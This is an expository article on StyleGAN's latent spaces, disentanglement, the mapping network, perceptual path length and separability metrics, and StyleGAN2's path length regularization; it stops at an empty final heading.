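# Disentanglement in StyleGAN's latent space and the unsupervised discovery of editing directions

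## GANs, latent codes and what disentanglement means

StyleGAN is a family of neural networks that generate images, best known for photorealistic faces of people who do not exist. Tero Karras, Samuli Laine and Timo Aila of Nvidia introduced it in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). StyleGAN makes each image from a list of 512 numbers, called the latent code, and changes to this code have surprisingly orderly effects. One change turns the head, for instance, and another ages the face, though StyleGAN is trained without labels for either. Much of the later research on StyleGAN is about where this order comes from and how to find the useful changes without first paying people to label thousands of pictures.

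StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise over many steps, have since overtaken GANs on quality and diversity (*Vision-centric generative AI models*, 2026). *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still recommends GANs when fast, one-step generation and fine control through the latent code matter more than following a text prompt closely.

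### Training two networks against each other

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed the scheme. A generator G turns a latent code z into an image G(z). A discriminator D takes any image x and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that x is a real training image. One quantity serves both networks:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

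E is an average, over real images x in the left term and over random codes z in the right term. Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it.

In each round, the program runs a batch of random codes through G and draws an equal number of real images. It adjusts D's weights slightly so that real images score higher and generated ones lower. Then it draws new codes and adjusts G's weights slightly so that the generated images score higher. Goodfellow and colleagues compare G to counterfeiters and D to police. In practice, they recommend updating G to maximize log D(G(z)) instead of minimizing log(1 − D(G(z))), which is nearly flat early in training, when D scores all of G's images near zero.

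"Generative Adversarial Nets" proves that if the generator G and discriminator D have unlimited capacity, and D reaches its optimum in every round, the generated images end up distributed exactly like the training images and D outputs ½ everywhere. In practice, training can collapse, so that G turns many different codes into the same image. In either case, G learns only from how real D rates its images.

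To measure how close a generator has come, most StyleGAN papers report the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, defined it. They pass 50,000 generated images through Inception-v3, an image-recognition network, and record the activations near its output. The real images go through the same network. Each set then reduces to a mean m and a covariance matrix C, and the score is

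FID = ‖m − m_real‖² + Tr(C + C_real − 2(C·C_real)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. If the network had a single output feature, this would be the squared difference of the two means plus the squared difference of the two standard deviations. Lower is better. Heusel and colleagues checked that FID rises steadily as they add noise, blur or black rectangles to real photographs. Their improved training rule took one early GAN from 21.4 to 12.5 on celebrity faces. Wu and colleagues now count FID among the metrics that no longer suffice, since a good score is compatible with bad spatial and physical reasoning. For GAN faces that hardly matters. The limitation that does matter here is that FID compares only the images, and two generators with equal FID can have very differently organized latent codes.

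### Why the input has no preferred directions

StyleGAN's input codes are vectors of 512 numbers, each drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The space of these codes is called Z. The density at z is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), so it depends only on the length of z. The distribution is therefore isotropic, meaning that rotating the space leaves it unchanged. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) use this symmetry in a proof about codes and boundaries to treat an arbitrary direction as the first coordinate without loss of generality.

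Rotating every code before it enters a trained generator G produces the same images with the same frequencies, so the adversarial loss and FID stay the same, but every coordinate has a new meaning. The generator's first layer can absorb this rotation because it already multiplies its input by a matrix. Nothing in the input distribution or the loss therefore favors coordinate 7 meaning "smile". If some directions in the latent space are special, that is due to G's weights.

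### Edits, and what a small step does

An edit adds a fixed vector to the code and generates the image again:

G(z) → G(z + αn)

The vector n is the direction, usually of length 1, and α is the strength, with a negative α giving the opposite change. Any n gives some edit, but most are useless. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, Voynov and Babenko (2020) show that moving along random directions changes handwritten digits in several respects at once. They asked eleven assessors to judge whether a direction does the same thing for different codes z and whether it changes a single property that is easy to name. A direction passed only if both answers were yes.

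A toy generator shows what can go wrong. It takes two latent numbers, z₁ and z₂, and outputs a shape with a brightness and a width. Near some starting code, the brightness and width change with z₁ and z₂ as follows.

| | per unit of z₁ | per unit of z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| change in brightness | 6 | 8 |
| change in width | −4 | 3 |

Raising z₁ by 1 to brighten the shape adds 6 units of brightness but also makes the shape 4 units narrower, so the edit is entangled. Raising z₂ instead is no better, because it widens the shape.

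The four numbers in the table form the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the code at one point. For a small α, G(z + αn) is approximately G(z) + αJn. The step n = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, changes brightness by 6 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.8 = 10 and width by −4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 0. The perpendicular step (−0.8, 0.6) changes brightness by 0 and width by 5. So the toy generator has one direction that changes only brightness and another that changes only width, both at an angle to the coordinate axes.

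The factors 10 and 5 are the singular values of J. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions, and the singular values are the factors by which it stretches them. Here J maps a circle of unit steps around z to an ellipse with half-axes 10 and 5.

Singular directions are not always disentangled, because perpendicular changes in the output are a matter of geometry, while "brightness" and "width" are categories that people choose. If the table had 2 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 2 in the bottom row, the singular values would be 3 and 1. The direction with the larger value would be (1, 1), scaled to unit length, which raises brightness and width together. There would still be disentangled directions, since (2, −1) changes brightness alone and (−1, 2) changes width alone. But these two are not perpendicular, so no search restricted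 to perpendicular directions can return them both.

A real generator that produces 1024 by 1024 colour images outputs about 3.1 million numbers per image, so its Jacobian J has about 3.1 million rows and 512 columns. J also differs from one latent code to the next, so a direction that changes a single attribute in one face may have a different effect on another.

### Directions from examples and labels

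Editing by direction is older than StyleGAN. Researchers working on language had noticed that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near the vector for "queen". Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried the same arithmetic on the latent codes of faces. With one example face per concept the results were unstable. With the average of three they became consistent, whereas the same sums on raw pixels gave a noisy overlap of misaligned faces. They also built a "turn" vector from averaged codes of faces looking left and faces looking right, and adding it to random codes reliably changed the pose. (Their codes had 100 numbers from a uniform distribution. That distribution fills a cube, so unlike a Gaussian it does have an orientation.)

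InterFaceGAN, a method by Shen and colleagues, finds an editing direction from thousands of generated faces instead of three or four hand-picked ones, which give only a rough estimate. They trained a classifier on CelebA, a labelled collection of celebrity photographs, to score faces for smile, age, gender and eyeglasses, and to locate facial landmarks from which they computed the pose. They then generated 500,000 faces from random codes and scored them all. For each attribute they kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and used 70% of these to fit a linear support vector machine, which separates the codes of the two groups with a flat boundary. The unit vector perpendicular to the boundary is the editing direction n.

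The flat boundary is an assumption, tested on a progressive GAN, StyleGAN's predecessor. On held-out faces with extreme scores, the boundaries classified at least 95.6% of codes correctly for every attribute. On the 480,000 other faces, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. Some of that drop probably comes from the scoring network, because middle-aged faces have no obvious right answer. The edits worked for moderate steps, but far from the boundary the face stopped looking like the same person. Random codes almost never fall that far out, with fewer than one in a million lying more than 5 units from the boundary.

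The editing directions were also entangled. Making a face older tended to make it male, and adding glasses changed both age and gender. The cosine between the age and gender directions was 0.49, so moving a code 2 units along age also moves it 0.98 units along gender. Shen and colleagues correct for this by using n_age − 0.49·n_gender as the new age direction. It has no component along gender and keeps 1 − 0.49², or 76%, of the movement along age.

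If each attribute score is a linear function of z, and z is an isotropic Gaussian, then the correlation between two scores equals the cosine between their directions. Age and gender correlated at 0.42 across the generated faces, reasonably near the cosine of 0.49. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, compared generated faces with the training photographs and found very similar correlations. Older people in the photographs were more often men with glasses. The generator had reproduced these correlations correctly, which made it hard to edit one attribute without changing the others.

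Subtracting from one direction its component along another does not always separate the two edits. In StyleGAN's intermediate latent space, W, Shen and colleagues found an age direction that also added glasses, even though it was almost perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction, so subtraction could barely change it. A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that two edits are independent.

The larger drawback is the need for labels. InterFaceGAN can handle a new attribute only if a classifier for it exists or somebody builds one. Its team labelled 4,000 bad images by hand to find a direction that repairs them. Voynov and Babenko object that such methods discover only the directions that researchers already expect. Methods that create their own training signal by automatically zooming or shifting images avoid the labelling, but they find only simple transformations like these. Neither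 kind of method will find a clean direction for a property that nobody thought to put in a dataset.

### Disentanglement, and the sense in which it emerges

A factor of variation is a property in which images differ, such as pose or hair colour. A complete list of these factors exists for some artificial datasets, but not for photographs of faces. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Shape3D, whose rendered scenes differ in exactly six factors: the object's size, shape and colour, the wall colour, the floor colour, and the viewing angle.

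A latent space is disentangled if each factor has its own direction or coordinate, and entangled otherwise. Definitions vary, but the StyleGAN paper describes their common goal as linear subspaces that each control one factor. *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) sets a stricter standard, requiring each coordinate to control one attribute and each attribute to be controlled by one coordinate. The toy generator in the table above meets the StyleGAN description but not the StyleSpace one.

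Many definitions also assume that the factors are statistically independent, which doesn't fit the age and glasses example well. Wang and colleagues describe a harder case, a pendulum under a lamp, where the positions of the lamp and the pendulum together determine the shadow. It isn't obvious whether the shadow should count as a separate factor. For editing, the working convention is that a user who asks for age should get only age, even if age and glasses often occur together in the data.

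Some GANs pursue disentanglement explicitly. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) explains that InfoGAN gives the generator an extra code and rewards it when the image preserves information about that code. StyleGAN's loss contains no such reward. Its disentanglement is emergent only in the sense that no term in the loss names a factor or reserves part of the code for one. Karras and his coauthors expected it anyway, because realistic images should be easier to generate from a disentangled representation. That is a conjecture about what training favours, and it needs further assumptions, since there is a proof that unlabelled data cannot identify the true factors without them. In StyleGAN, the obvious place to look for those assumptions is the architecture.

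## The mapping network: how StyleGAN builds a less entangled latent space

A traditional GAN generator takes the latent code z into its first layer and builds the image from there. StyleGAN adds a mapping network f, which first converts z into an intermediate code w. Both codes are 512 numbers long. The synthesis network g, which generates the image, receives w instead of z. Most later editing methods work in W, the space of these intermediate codes, or in quantities derived from it, because W is less entangled than Z, the space of the original codes. It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from the mapping network, since StyleGAN also changed several other parts of the generator.

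### From z to an image

The mapping network has eight fully connected layers. Each layer computes

h → φ(Ah + b)

where A is a learned 512 × 512 matrix, b is a learned vector of 512 biases, and φ multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 and leaves positive ones alone. The first h is z and the last is w. Without φ, the eight layers would collapse into a single linear map, and w would have a Gaussian distribution like z, only stretched and rotated. With φ, the distribution can take many other shapes. The mapping network is small, with about 2.1 million of the generator's 26.2 million weights. Greater depth tended to make training unstable, so Karras, Laine and Aila gave this network a learning rate 100 times lower than the rest.

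The synthesis network has 18 convolution layers, two for each resolution from 4 × 4 to 1024 × 1024 pixels. Each layer produces a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing how strongly some visual pattern is present at each position. A learned affine map (a matrix plus a bias vector, different for each layer) turns w into two numbers per feature map, a scale y_s and a bias y_b. These numbers are the layer's style. The layer applies them through adaptive instance normalization, or AdaIN, an operation from research on redrawing one picture in the style of another:

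AdaIN(xᵢ, y) = y_s,i · (xᵢ − μ(xᵢ)) / σ(xᵢ) + y_b,i

Here xᵢ is the i-th feature map, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over all positions. If a map has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, normalization turns a value of 7 into (7 − 3)/2 = 2, and a style with scale 1.5 and bias 1 turns that into 4. A style can strengthen or weaken a pattern across the whole image, but it can't place the pattern in one spot. Because the next AdaIN normalizes again, each style controls only one convolution before the next style replaces it.

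The latent code enters the synthesis network only through the styles. The network starts from a learned 4 × 4 × 512 array of constants, which is the same for every image. Karras, Laine and Aila first kept the usual input layer alongside the styles, but found to their surprise that the network no longer benefited from it. On FFHQ, their collection of 70,000 varied face photographs, a well-tuned traditional generator had an FID of 5.25. Adding the mapping network and styles lowered it to 4.85, and then removing the input layer left it almost unchanged at 4.88.

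After each convolution, the synthesis network also adds a fresh grid of Gaussian noise, scaled by a learned factor for each feature map. This improved FID to 4.42. The noise determines where individual hairs, freckles and pores go, but does not change pose or identity. A traditional generator has to produce such details from its earlier activations, which uses up capacity and often leaves visible repetition. StyleGAN learns to divide the work this way without explicit supervision because a style acts on complete feature maps, which suits pose or lighting, while noise is independent at every pixel. A generator that used noise to set the pose would draw inconsistent faces, and the discriminator would penalize them.

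Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, replaced AdaIN in the second version, StyleGAN2. Most StyleGAN images contained a blob resembling a water droplet, and they traced it to AdaIN, which erases the strengths of the feature maps relative to each other. They think the generator got around this by producing a strong spike in one place, which dominates the map's statistics and so sets the scale everywhere else. In StyleGAN2, the style multiplies the convolution weights instead. If u_ijk is the weight from input map i to output map j at position k of the filter, and s_i is the style's scale for map i, the layer uses

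u″_ijk = s_i·u_ijk / √( Σ_i,k (s_i·u_ijk)² + ε )

with a tiny ε to avoid division by zero. For independent inputs with standard deviation 1, this "demodulation" gives outputs with standard deviation 1 as well. It relies on what the statistics should be and never measures them in the actual image, so a spike has no effect on it. The droplets disappeared. StyleGAN2 kept the eight-layer mapping network.

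### Style mixing, truncation and W+

Since w enters each layer separately, different layers can use different codes. Style mixing maps two inputs z₁ and z₂ to w₁ and w₂, then feeds w₁ to the layers before some crossover point and w₂ to the layers after it. When Karras, Laine and Aila copied only the 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 styles from a second face, the resulting image had the second face's pose, face shape, general hairstyle and eyeglasses but kept the first face's colours. The 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 styles carried smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. The remaining layers mostly carried the colour scheme and fine texture.

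Shen and colleagues later measured this with their labelled directions, by adding a direction to w in only some layers and scoring the new face with a classifier. The pose direction raised the pose score by 0.51 when applied to all layers and by 0.42 when applied to just the two 4 × 4 layers. For gender, the two 8 × 8 layers gave a gain of 0.44, compared with 0.45 for all layers. The effect on age was more spread out, with gains of around 0.2 from each resolution between 8 × 8 and 32 × 32. The ten layers from 64 × 64 up hardly affected any of the five attributes. So the layers separate some factors because those factors appear at different scales. This disentanglement comes from the per-layer styles and would exist whether or not the code had passed through the mapping network.

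Karras, Laine and Aila also used mixing during training, on 90% of the images, to keep the network from depending on neighbouring layers sharing a code. This made the generator more tolerant of mixed codes, with an FID of 5.11 when each image used two codes, compared with 8.22 for a generator trained without mixing. Mixing isn't essential, though. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), which introduced StyleGAN3, notes that mixing is known to hurt on many complex datasets, and that obviously broken images stayed rare in StyleGAN3 without it.

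Truncation trades variety for quality by pulling w toward the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with ψ below 1

At ψ = 0 every latent code gives the same average-looking face. A negative ψ gives a sort of anti-face, in which viewpoint, age, glasses, hair length and often gender flip. The software that Karras, Laine and Aila released applies ψ = 0.7 to the first eight layers by default. Shen and colleagues used the same setting in all their StyleGAN experiments, so their edits start near the middle of W, where the generator was trained on the most samples.

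Since each layer can have its own code, all 18 codes can also be chosen freely. *Image2StyleGAN* (2019) introduced this extended space, W+, in which each element consists of 18 w vectors, or 9,216 numbers. Editing a real photograph requires first finding a code that reproduces it. Searching in W gave poor likenesses, but searching in W+ worked. Karras and colleagues see a drawback in W+ because it can reproduce even pictures that should have no latent code. A close reproduction is therefore no evidence that the code lies in a region the generator has learned to handle.

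Codes from W+ match a photograph better than codes from W, but they gave worse results in one test of editing. In *StyleGAN2 Distillation for Feed-forward Image Manipulation*, Viazovetskyi, Ivashkin and Kashin (2020) asked people to compare two gender swaps of the same face. One swap came from a separate network trained for the task, and the other from adding a gender vector to a code for the photograph. The swap made with the vector won 22% of comparisons on quality when the code came from W, and 11% when it came from W+.

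### Why a Gaussian input has to be warped

The case for W starts from combinations of features that are missing from the training data. Suppose that half the people in the training photographs are men and 40% have long hair, but none of the men do. Suppose also that the generator sets gender from one coordinate of z and hair length from another. The coordinates of z are independent, so the generator would draw long-haired men with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The discriminator would learn to reject these images because the training data has none like them.

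Setting the two directions more than 90° apart helps a little. Suppose each attribute switches on when z crosses a flat boundary through the centre of the Gaussian. If θ is the angle between the two directions, both attributes are on for a fraction (180° − θ)/360° of the codes. That is 25% at 90° and still 8% at 150°, and it reaches zero only at 180°, when the directions are opposite. Moving the hair boundary off-centre, so that its attribute is on for 40% of codes instead of 50%, changes these percentages. Some codes will still have both attributes, because two half-spaces always overlap unless their directions are opposite, and a Gaussian puts some probability everywhere.

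Opposite directions do reproduce the right frequencies. Men could occupy one half of a single axis, with short-haired women in the next 10% and long-haired women in the far 40%. But hair length and gender would then share one direction, so any edit along it that changes one would also affect the other. The only other option is to bend the boundaries so that they enclose no long-haired men. The directions then differ from place to place, and a step that lengthens one person's hair will change another person's gender. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* concludes that Z cannot be fully disentangled for typical datasets.

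W avoids this because its distribution is learned. For example, the mapping network f could spread the codes w over a square with one corner missing. Gender would vary in a straight line along one side and hair length along the other, with the missing corner corresponding to long-haired men. The remaining L-shape is connected, so a continuous f can produce it from a Gaussian.

The argument is narrower than it may look. Ordinary correlation between attributes does not force any warping. As with the age and gender directions above, two directions in a Gaussian Z can lean toward each other to produce it, and some step still changes one attribute alone. What a linear function of a Gaussian cannot produce is a joint distribution with an empty corner, or any other shape that isn't Gaussian. Face photographs probably contain few combinations that never occur and a great many that are merely rare,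 so how much warping the data require is an empirical matter. (Most artificial datasets for studying disentanglement include every combination equally often, so the problem never arises in them.)

W can be straight, but it doesn't have to be. The mapping network could leave the codes roughly as they are, and the synthesis network could do all the bending. Karras, Laine and Aila conjecture, as described earlier, that training discourages this. They don't derive the conjecture from the loss, so evidence for it has to come from measurements.

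Even a perfectly straight W would leave a problem for editing, because giving a man long hair moves w into the empty corner, where training never tested the synthesis network's output. *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025) describes a similar failure in W+, where an existing text-guided editor for StyleGAN2 was used to add bangs to a man's face, a combination that is scarce in the data. The edit also changed layers tied to gender, facial structure and makeup, and the man's identity shifted noticeably. The editor may be partly at fault, since it chose the change to the code. Still, Shen and colleagues had noticed in the first StyleGAN that W sometimes stores attributes that are correlated in the data as a single coupled "style", so the mapping network evidently doesn't always separate them, even though it is free to.

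### Two ways to measure the warp

The existing disentanglement scores needed an encoder to turn images back into latent codes, and a GAN doesn't have one. Karras, Laine and Aila proposed two scores that don't need an encoder.

Perceptual path length, or PPL, measures how fast the image changes along a path between two codes. It relies on a distance d between images, calculated from the activations of VGG16, an image-recognition network, with weights fitted to human judgments of similarity. In W the metric is

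l_W = E[ d( g(lerp(w₁, w₂; t)), g(lerp(w₁, w₂; t + ε)) ) / ε² ]

where w₁ = f(z₁) and w₂ = f(z₂) come from two random inputs, lerp(w₁, w₂; t) = w₁ + t(w₂ − w₁) is the point a fraction t of the way along the straight line between them, and ε = 0.0001. The division is by ε² because d behaves like a squared distance. The average runs over 100,000 samples, and the images are crops of the face. For Z the formula is

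l_Z = E[ d( G(slerp(z₁, z₂; t)), G(slerp(z₁, z₂; t + ε)) ) / ε² ]

with slerp following an arc instead of a straight line, because StyleGAN normalizes its input codes. The full-path version draws t uniformly between 0 and 1. The endpoint version uses only t = 0 or t = 1, so it measures the change at codes that the generator would actually receive.

If the path from one smiling woman to another passes through a man with glasses, the image must change quickly along the way, and PPL is high. So PPL detects a warped space. It is the average squared size of J(w₂ − w₁), where J is the Jacobian of the map from w to the image's VGG16 features. Making every w ten times larger and shrinking the affine maps to match would leave PPL unchanged, which is why the scores for Z and W can be compared.

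PPL does not measure which factors a direction mixes. In the first toy generator, brightness changed by 6 per unit of the first coordinate and 8 per unit of the second, and width by −4 and 3. The squared change in output for a random unit step averages (6² + 8² + 4² + 3²)/2 = 62.5. A generator in which one coordinate controls only brightness, at 10 per unit, and the other only width, at 5 per unit, has the same average, (10² + 5²)/2. A generator that drew the same face for every code would have a PPL of 0, the best possible score.

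Linear separability asks whether flat boundaries can sort the codes by attribute. Karras, Laine and Aila trained 40 classifiers, one for each attribute labelled in CelebA, such as gender. For each attribute they generated 200,000 images, scored them and discarded the half on which the classifier was least confident. They then fitted a linear support vector machine to the remaining codes. If Yᵢ is the classifier's verdict on attribute i and Xᵢ is the side of the boundary on which the code falls, the score is

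exp( Σᵢ H(Yᵢ | Xᵢ) )

The conditional entropy H(Yᵢ | Xᵢ) is the uncertainty that remains about the attribute once the side is known. It is zero if the boundary sorts the codes perfectly, so the best possible score is 1. The score is the exponential of a sum of 40 terms, so it exaggerates small differences. A score of 6.81 corresponds to an average of 0.069 bits of uncertainty per attribute, and 3.79 to 0.048 bits. For an attribute that half the faces have, an error on one code in 200 is enough to leave 0.045 bits of uncertainty.

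This metric can also miss entanglement. A good score shows that attributes have straight directions, but those directions can coincide. In the example above, gender and hair length could lie on one axis with opposite signs. Flat boundaries would then classify images perfectly by either attribute, although no edit could change one without the other.

### What the measurements support

The FFHQ results from the 2018 paper are as follows. Lower is better in every column.

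| Generator | Space | FID | PPL, full path | PPL, endpoints | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, no mapping network | Z | 5.25 | 412.0 | 415.3 | 10.78 |
| Traditional, 8 mapping layers | Z | 4.87 | 896.2 | 902.0 | 170.29 |
| Traditional, 8 mapping layers | W | 4.87 | 324.5 | 212.2 | 6.52 |
| Style-based, 8 layers, no noise, no mixing | W | 4.88 | 446.2 | 376.6 | 3.61 |
| Style-based, 8 layers, noise, no mixing | W | 4.42 | 200.5 | 160.6 | 3.54 |
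| Style-based, no mapping network | Z | 5.06 | 283.5 | 285.5 | 9.88 |
| Style-based, 1 mapping layer | W | 4.60 | 219.9 | 209.4 | 6.81 |
| Style-based, 2 mapping layers | W | 4.43 | 217.8 | 199.9 | 6.25 |
| Full StyleGAN (8 layers, noise, mixing) | W | 4.40 | 234.0 | 195.9 | 3.79 |

The Z of a traditional generator without a mapping network is a fairer baseline for W than the Z of a generator trained with one. Against that baseline, adding a mapping network shortens the full path length by 21%, from 412.0 in Z to 324.5 in W, nearly halves the endpoint path length, and improves separability from 10.78 to 6.52. These gains occur without any styles or noise inputs. Comparing Z and W within the same trained network exaggerates the improvement. Once a mapping network can compensate for entanglement in Z, nothing in training keeps Z disentangled, and it becomes far more entangled than it was without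 one. In the traditional generator with a mapping network, the full path length is 896.2 in Z and 324.5 in W. Karras and colleagues report a similar gap for the released StyleGAN, with 664.9 in Z and 233.3 in W.

In the style-based generator, path length depends mostly on whether the network has noise inputs. The version with a mapping network but no noise inputs had a full path length of 446.2, worse than the traditional generator's 412.0. Adding noise cut it to 200.5 but barely changed separability, from 3.61 to 3.54. A likely reason is that without noise inputs the network has to compute the position of every hair from w, so even a tiny step in w rearranges the hair and increases the measured image distance. If so, the drop in path length has little to do with age, pose or gender becoming less entangled. The main comparison between StyleGAN and the traditional generator, which had no noise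 inputs, combines the effect of noise with that of disentanglement.

Training with mixing raised the path length again, from 200.5 to 234.0, and slightly worsened separability. Karras, Laine and Aila suspect that mixing makes it harder for W to encode factors that span several scales. Age would be an example, since its effects are spread over many layers.

PPL also reacts to details of the layers that have no obvious connection with factors of variation. When Karras and colleagues swapped AdaIN for demodulation and made a few related changes, the endpoint figure fell by 17% on faces and by 42% on cars, with hardly any change in FID. (They measure PPL on the whole image instead of a face crop, so their numbers and those in the table do not compare directly.)

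Separability is better evidence for the mapping network. Without it, the style-based generator scores 9.88, close to the traditional generator's 10.78, so styles and noise alone improve separability only a little. One mapping layer brings the score to 6.81, two bring it to 6.25 and eight to 3.79. The full path length shows no such trend with depth. It is lowest with two layers and a little higher with eight, though Karras, Laine and Aila do not report how much it varies between training runs. Some later generators use a shallow mapping network. *'Tax-free' 3DMM Conditional Face Generation* (2023), a StyleGAN2-based system for faces with a controllable 3D shape, uses two mapping layers and cuts z to 64 numbers.

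In Z, perceptual path length is practically the same whether it is measured along full paths or only at their endpoints. In W, the endpoint value is lower in every row, as Karras, Laine and Aila had predicted. This gap is consistent with W having missing corners. Random codes never land in a missing corner, but a straight line between the codes for a long-haired woman and a short-haired man can cross one, and the synthesis network has not been trained there.

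Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation*, examined these gaps in StyleGAN2. They computed the Jacobian of the mapping network up to each of its eight layers and found that its singular values become more unequal with depth. At the last layer, the 150th largest is only about 0.005 times the largest, so a small change in z moves w almost entirely within fewer than 150 of the 512 available dimensions. They also moved w two units along each singular direction and searched for a z that would produce the new code. The remaining error was larger for directions with smaller singular values. Around any given code, the generator therefore uses only a small part of W's 512 dimensions, and an arbitrary direction n will usually point outside that part.

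Choi and colleagues then measured how much the slice tilts from one place to another. A direction can work for every face only if the slice keeps roughly the same orientation throughout. The slice tilted less in W than in the outputs of the earlier mapping layers, which suggests that the later layers straighten the space as well as thin it. Although the measure uses no attribute labels, it correlated strongly with a disentanglement score that does use them.

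Tests of actual edits mostly agree that W is less entangled than Z. *Disentangled Inference for GANs with Latently Invertible Autoencoder* (2019) interpolated between pairs of StyleGAN faces and found that the person's identity changed sharply in Z but smoothly in W. Shen and colleagues found the two spaces about equally good for small edits. Over longer distances, turning the head in Z could change the skin colour, and W was more robust. They also used a face recognition network to rate how different the edited person looked, on a scale from 0 to 1. For age edits the difference was 0.47 in Z and 0.28 in W, and W was also better for smile, gender and eyeglasses. For pose, W was slightly worse, at 0.46 against 0.41 in Z. These figures depend on how far each edit moves the code, and steps in Z and W have no common unit, so the size of W's advantage is uncertain.

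A latent distribution can also be learned without a mapping network. *StyleGenes* (Ntavelis, Shahbazi and colleagues, 2023) removed the mapping network from StyleGAN2 and assembled each code from short pieces called genes. In one version, the code has 64 genes of 8 numbers each. The model learns 256 variants of each gene and picks one variant per gene at random, which allows 256⁶⁴ different codes. FID was slightly better than with a mapping network on FFHQ (5.11 against 5.3) and slightly worse on animal faces.

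Ntavelis and colleagues also report that their codes are less entangled, because they could predict nine facial attributes from them with 90% accuracy on average, compared with 80% for the mapping network. That comparison is suspect, because their accuracy for "male" with the mapping network was 49.74%, no better than chance, whereas Shen and colleagues could separate men from women in W with a flat boundary. The prediction method probably suits discrete genes better. The image quality is more interesting. The genes are independent of each other, so every combination of variants can occur, and the synthesis network has to deal with missing attribute combinations some other way. It evidently can, since the generated faces still showed the strong correlation between being male and having a beard.

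Some evidence counts against the conjecture that training favours a disentangled W. Karras, Laine and Aila tracked FID and path length throughout training. Even after the network had reached full resolution, FID kept improving slowly while path lengths in W slowly rose, which they interpreted as a trade-off between image quality and disentanglement. If there is pressure toward a disentangled W, the adversarial loss evidently doesn't sustain it to the end of training. They wondered whether training could encourage shorter paths without harming FID, and StyleGAN2 adds an explicit penalty, path length regularization, for this purpose.

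## Path length regularization in StyleGAN2

Karras and colleagues added path length regularization to StyleGAN2 mainly to improve image quality. They had noticed that perceptual path length (PPL), which measures how fast the image changes along a path in latent space, picks up defects that FID misses. Their clearest example is two generators trained on LSUN Cat, a large collection of cat photographs. Both have an FID of 8.53. They also have similar precision (the share of generated images that resemble training images), at 0.64 and 0.62, and similar recall (the share of training images that the generator could have produced), at 0.28 and 0.29. But their PPLs are 924 and 387, and the generator with the lower PPL produces cat-shaped objects more often. Two car generators with the same FID of 3.27 differ in the same way, with PPLs of 1485 and 437.

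FID probably misses the difference because it is computed with an image-recognition network, and such networks rely more on texture than on shape. They can respond to a shapeless patch of realistic fur much as they would to a cat.

In each pair, though, one generator is the original StyleGAN and the other is an early snapshot of StyleGAN2, so they differ in architecture as well as smoothness. A comparison within a single generator avoids this difference in architecture. Karras and colleagues measured path length around individual latent codes in the original StyleGAN trained on cats. The 10% of images with the lowest path lengths were clearly more coherent than the 10% with the highest.

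Karras and colleagues think the correlation comes from how a generator adapts to the discriminator. Suppose that 10% of latent codes produce broken cats. Training could repair those cats, or it could stretch the good part of the latent space until only 1% of codes land on broken ones. Stretching is more direct and immediately improves the average image. But the image then changes from a good cat to a broken one and back over a much shorter distance, so path length is high there. They think these distortions accumulate, which makes training harder and eventually hurts the images. The correlation doesn't establish this hypothesis, because places where the image changes quickly might simply be hard for the network to draw well.

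StyleGAN2's path length penalty encourages every step of a given size in W to change the image by the same, non-zero amount. It does not minimize path length directly, because that would favor a generator that outputs the same image for every latent code.

### How the penalty works

The training loss of the generator gets an extra term:

E( ‖Jᵀy‖ − a )²

Here J is the Jacobian of the synthesis network g at a code w, Jᵀ is its transpose, y is an image-sized array of Gaussian noise, and a is a target length. The average is over random codes w = f(z) and random y.

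The path length regularizer measures changes in raw pixel values, whereas PPL measures changes in VGG16 features. Training therefore does not optimize PPL itself, which makes a lower PPL stronger evidence that the generator is smoother. Karras and colleagues suggest replacing pixel distance with a learned feature distance in future work.

At full resolution J has about 1.6 billion entries, far too many to compute in every training step. The penalty needs only the product Jᵀy, and

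Jᵀy = ∇_w ( g(w)·y )

The program generates an image g(w), multiplies it by the noise image pixel by pixel, and sums the products. Ordinary backpropagation from this sum to w gives the 512-entry vector Jᵀy. The program then takes the length of this vector, subtracts *a*, and squares the result.

The target a is a running average of the lengths, and each update keeps 99% of the old value and takes 1% from the newest length. Karras and colleagues found that a fixed target made results less consistent across runs and datasets, although in theory it would also work because later layers could rescale the output. If a fixed target doesn't match the scale of the freshly initialized network, training uses its critical early steps to adjust the overall size of the weights.

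At 1024 × 1024 pixels, the penalty has a weight of 1/(9 × 1024²) in the loss, about one ten-millionth. The size of ‖Jᵀy‖² partly offsets this small weight, since it adds up contributions from every pixel and grows with the resolution.

The penalty still takes a fair amount of computation, so StyleGAN2 computes it only in every eighth generator update and multiplies it by eight to compensate. Karras and colleagues call this lazy regularization. They first tried it on an existing discriminator penalty, applying it once every 16 updates. The less frequent updates did not worsen FID, which went from 4.39 to 4.38 on faces and from 3.04 to 2.83 on cars.

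### What an exact solution would look like

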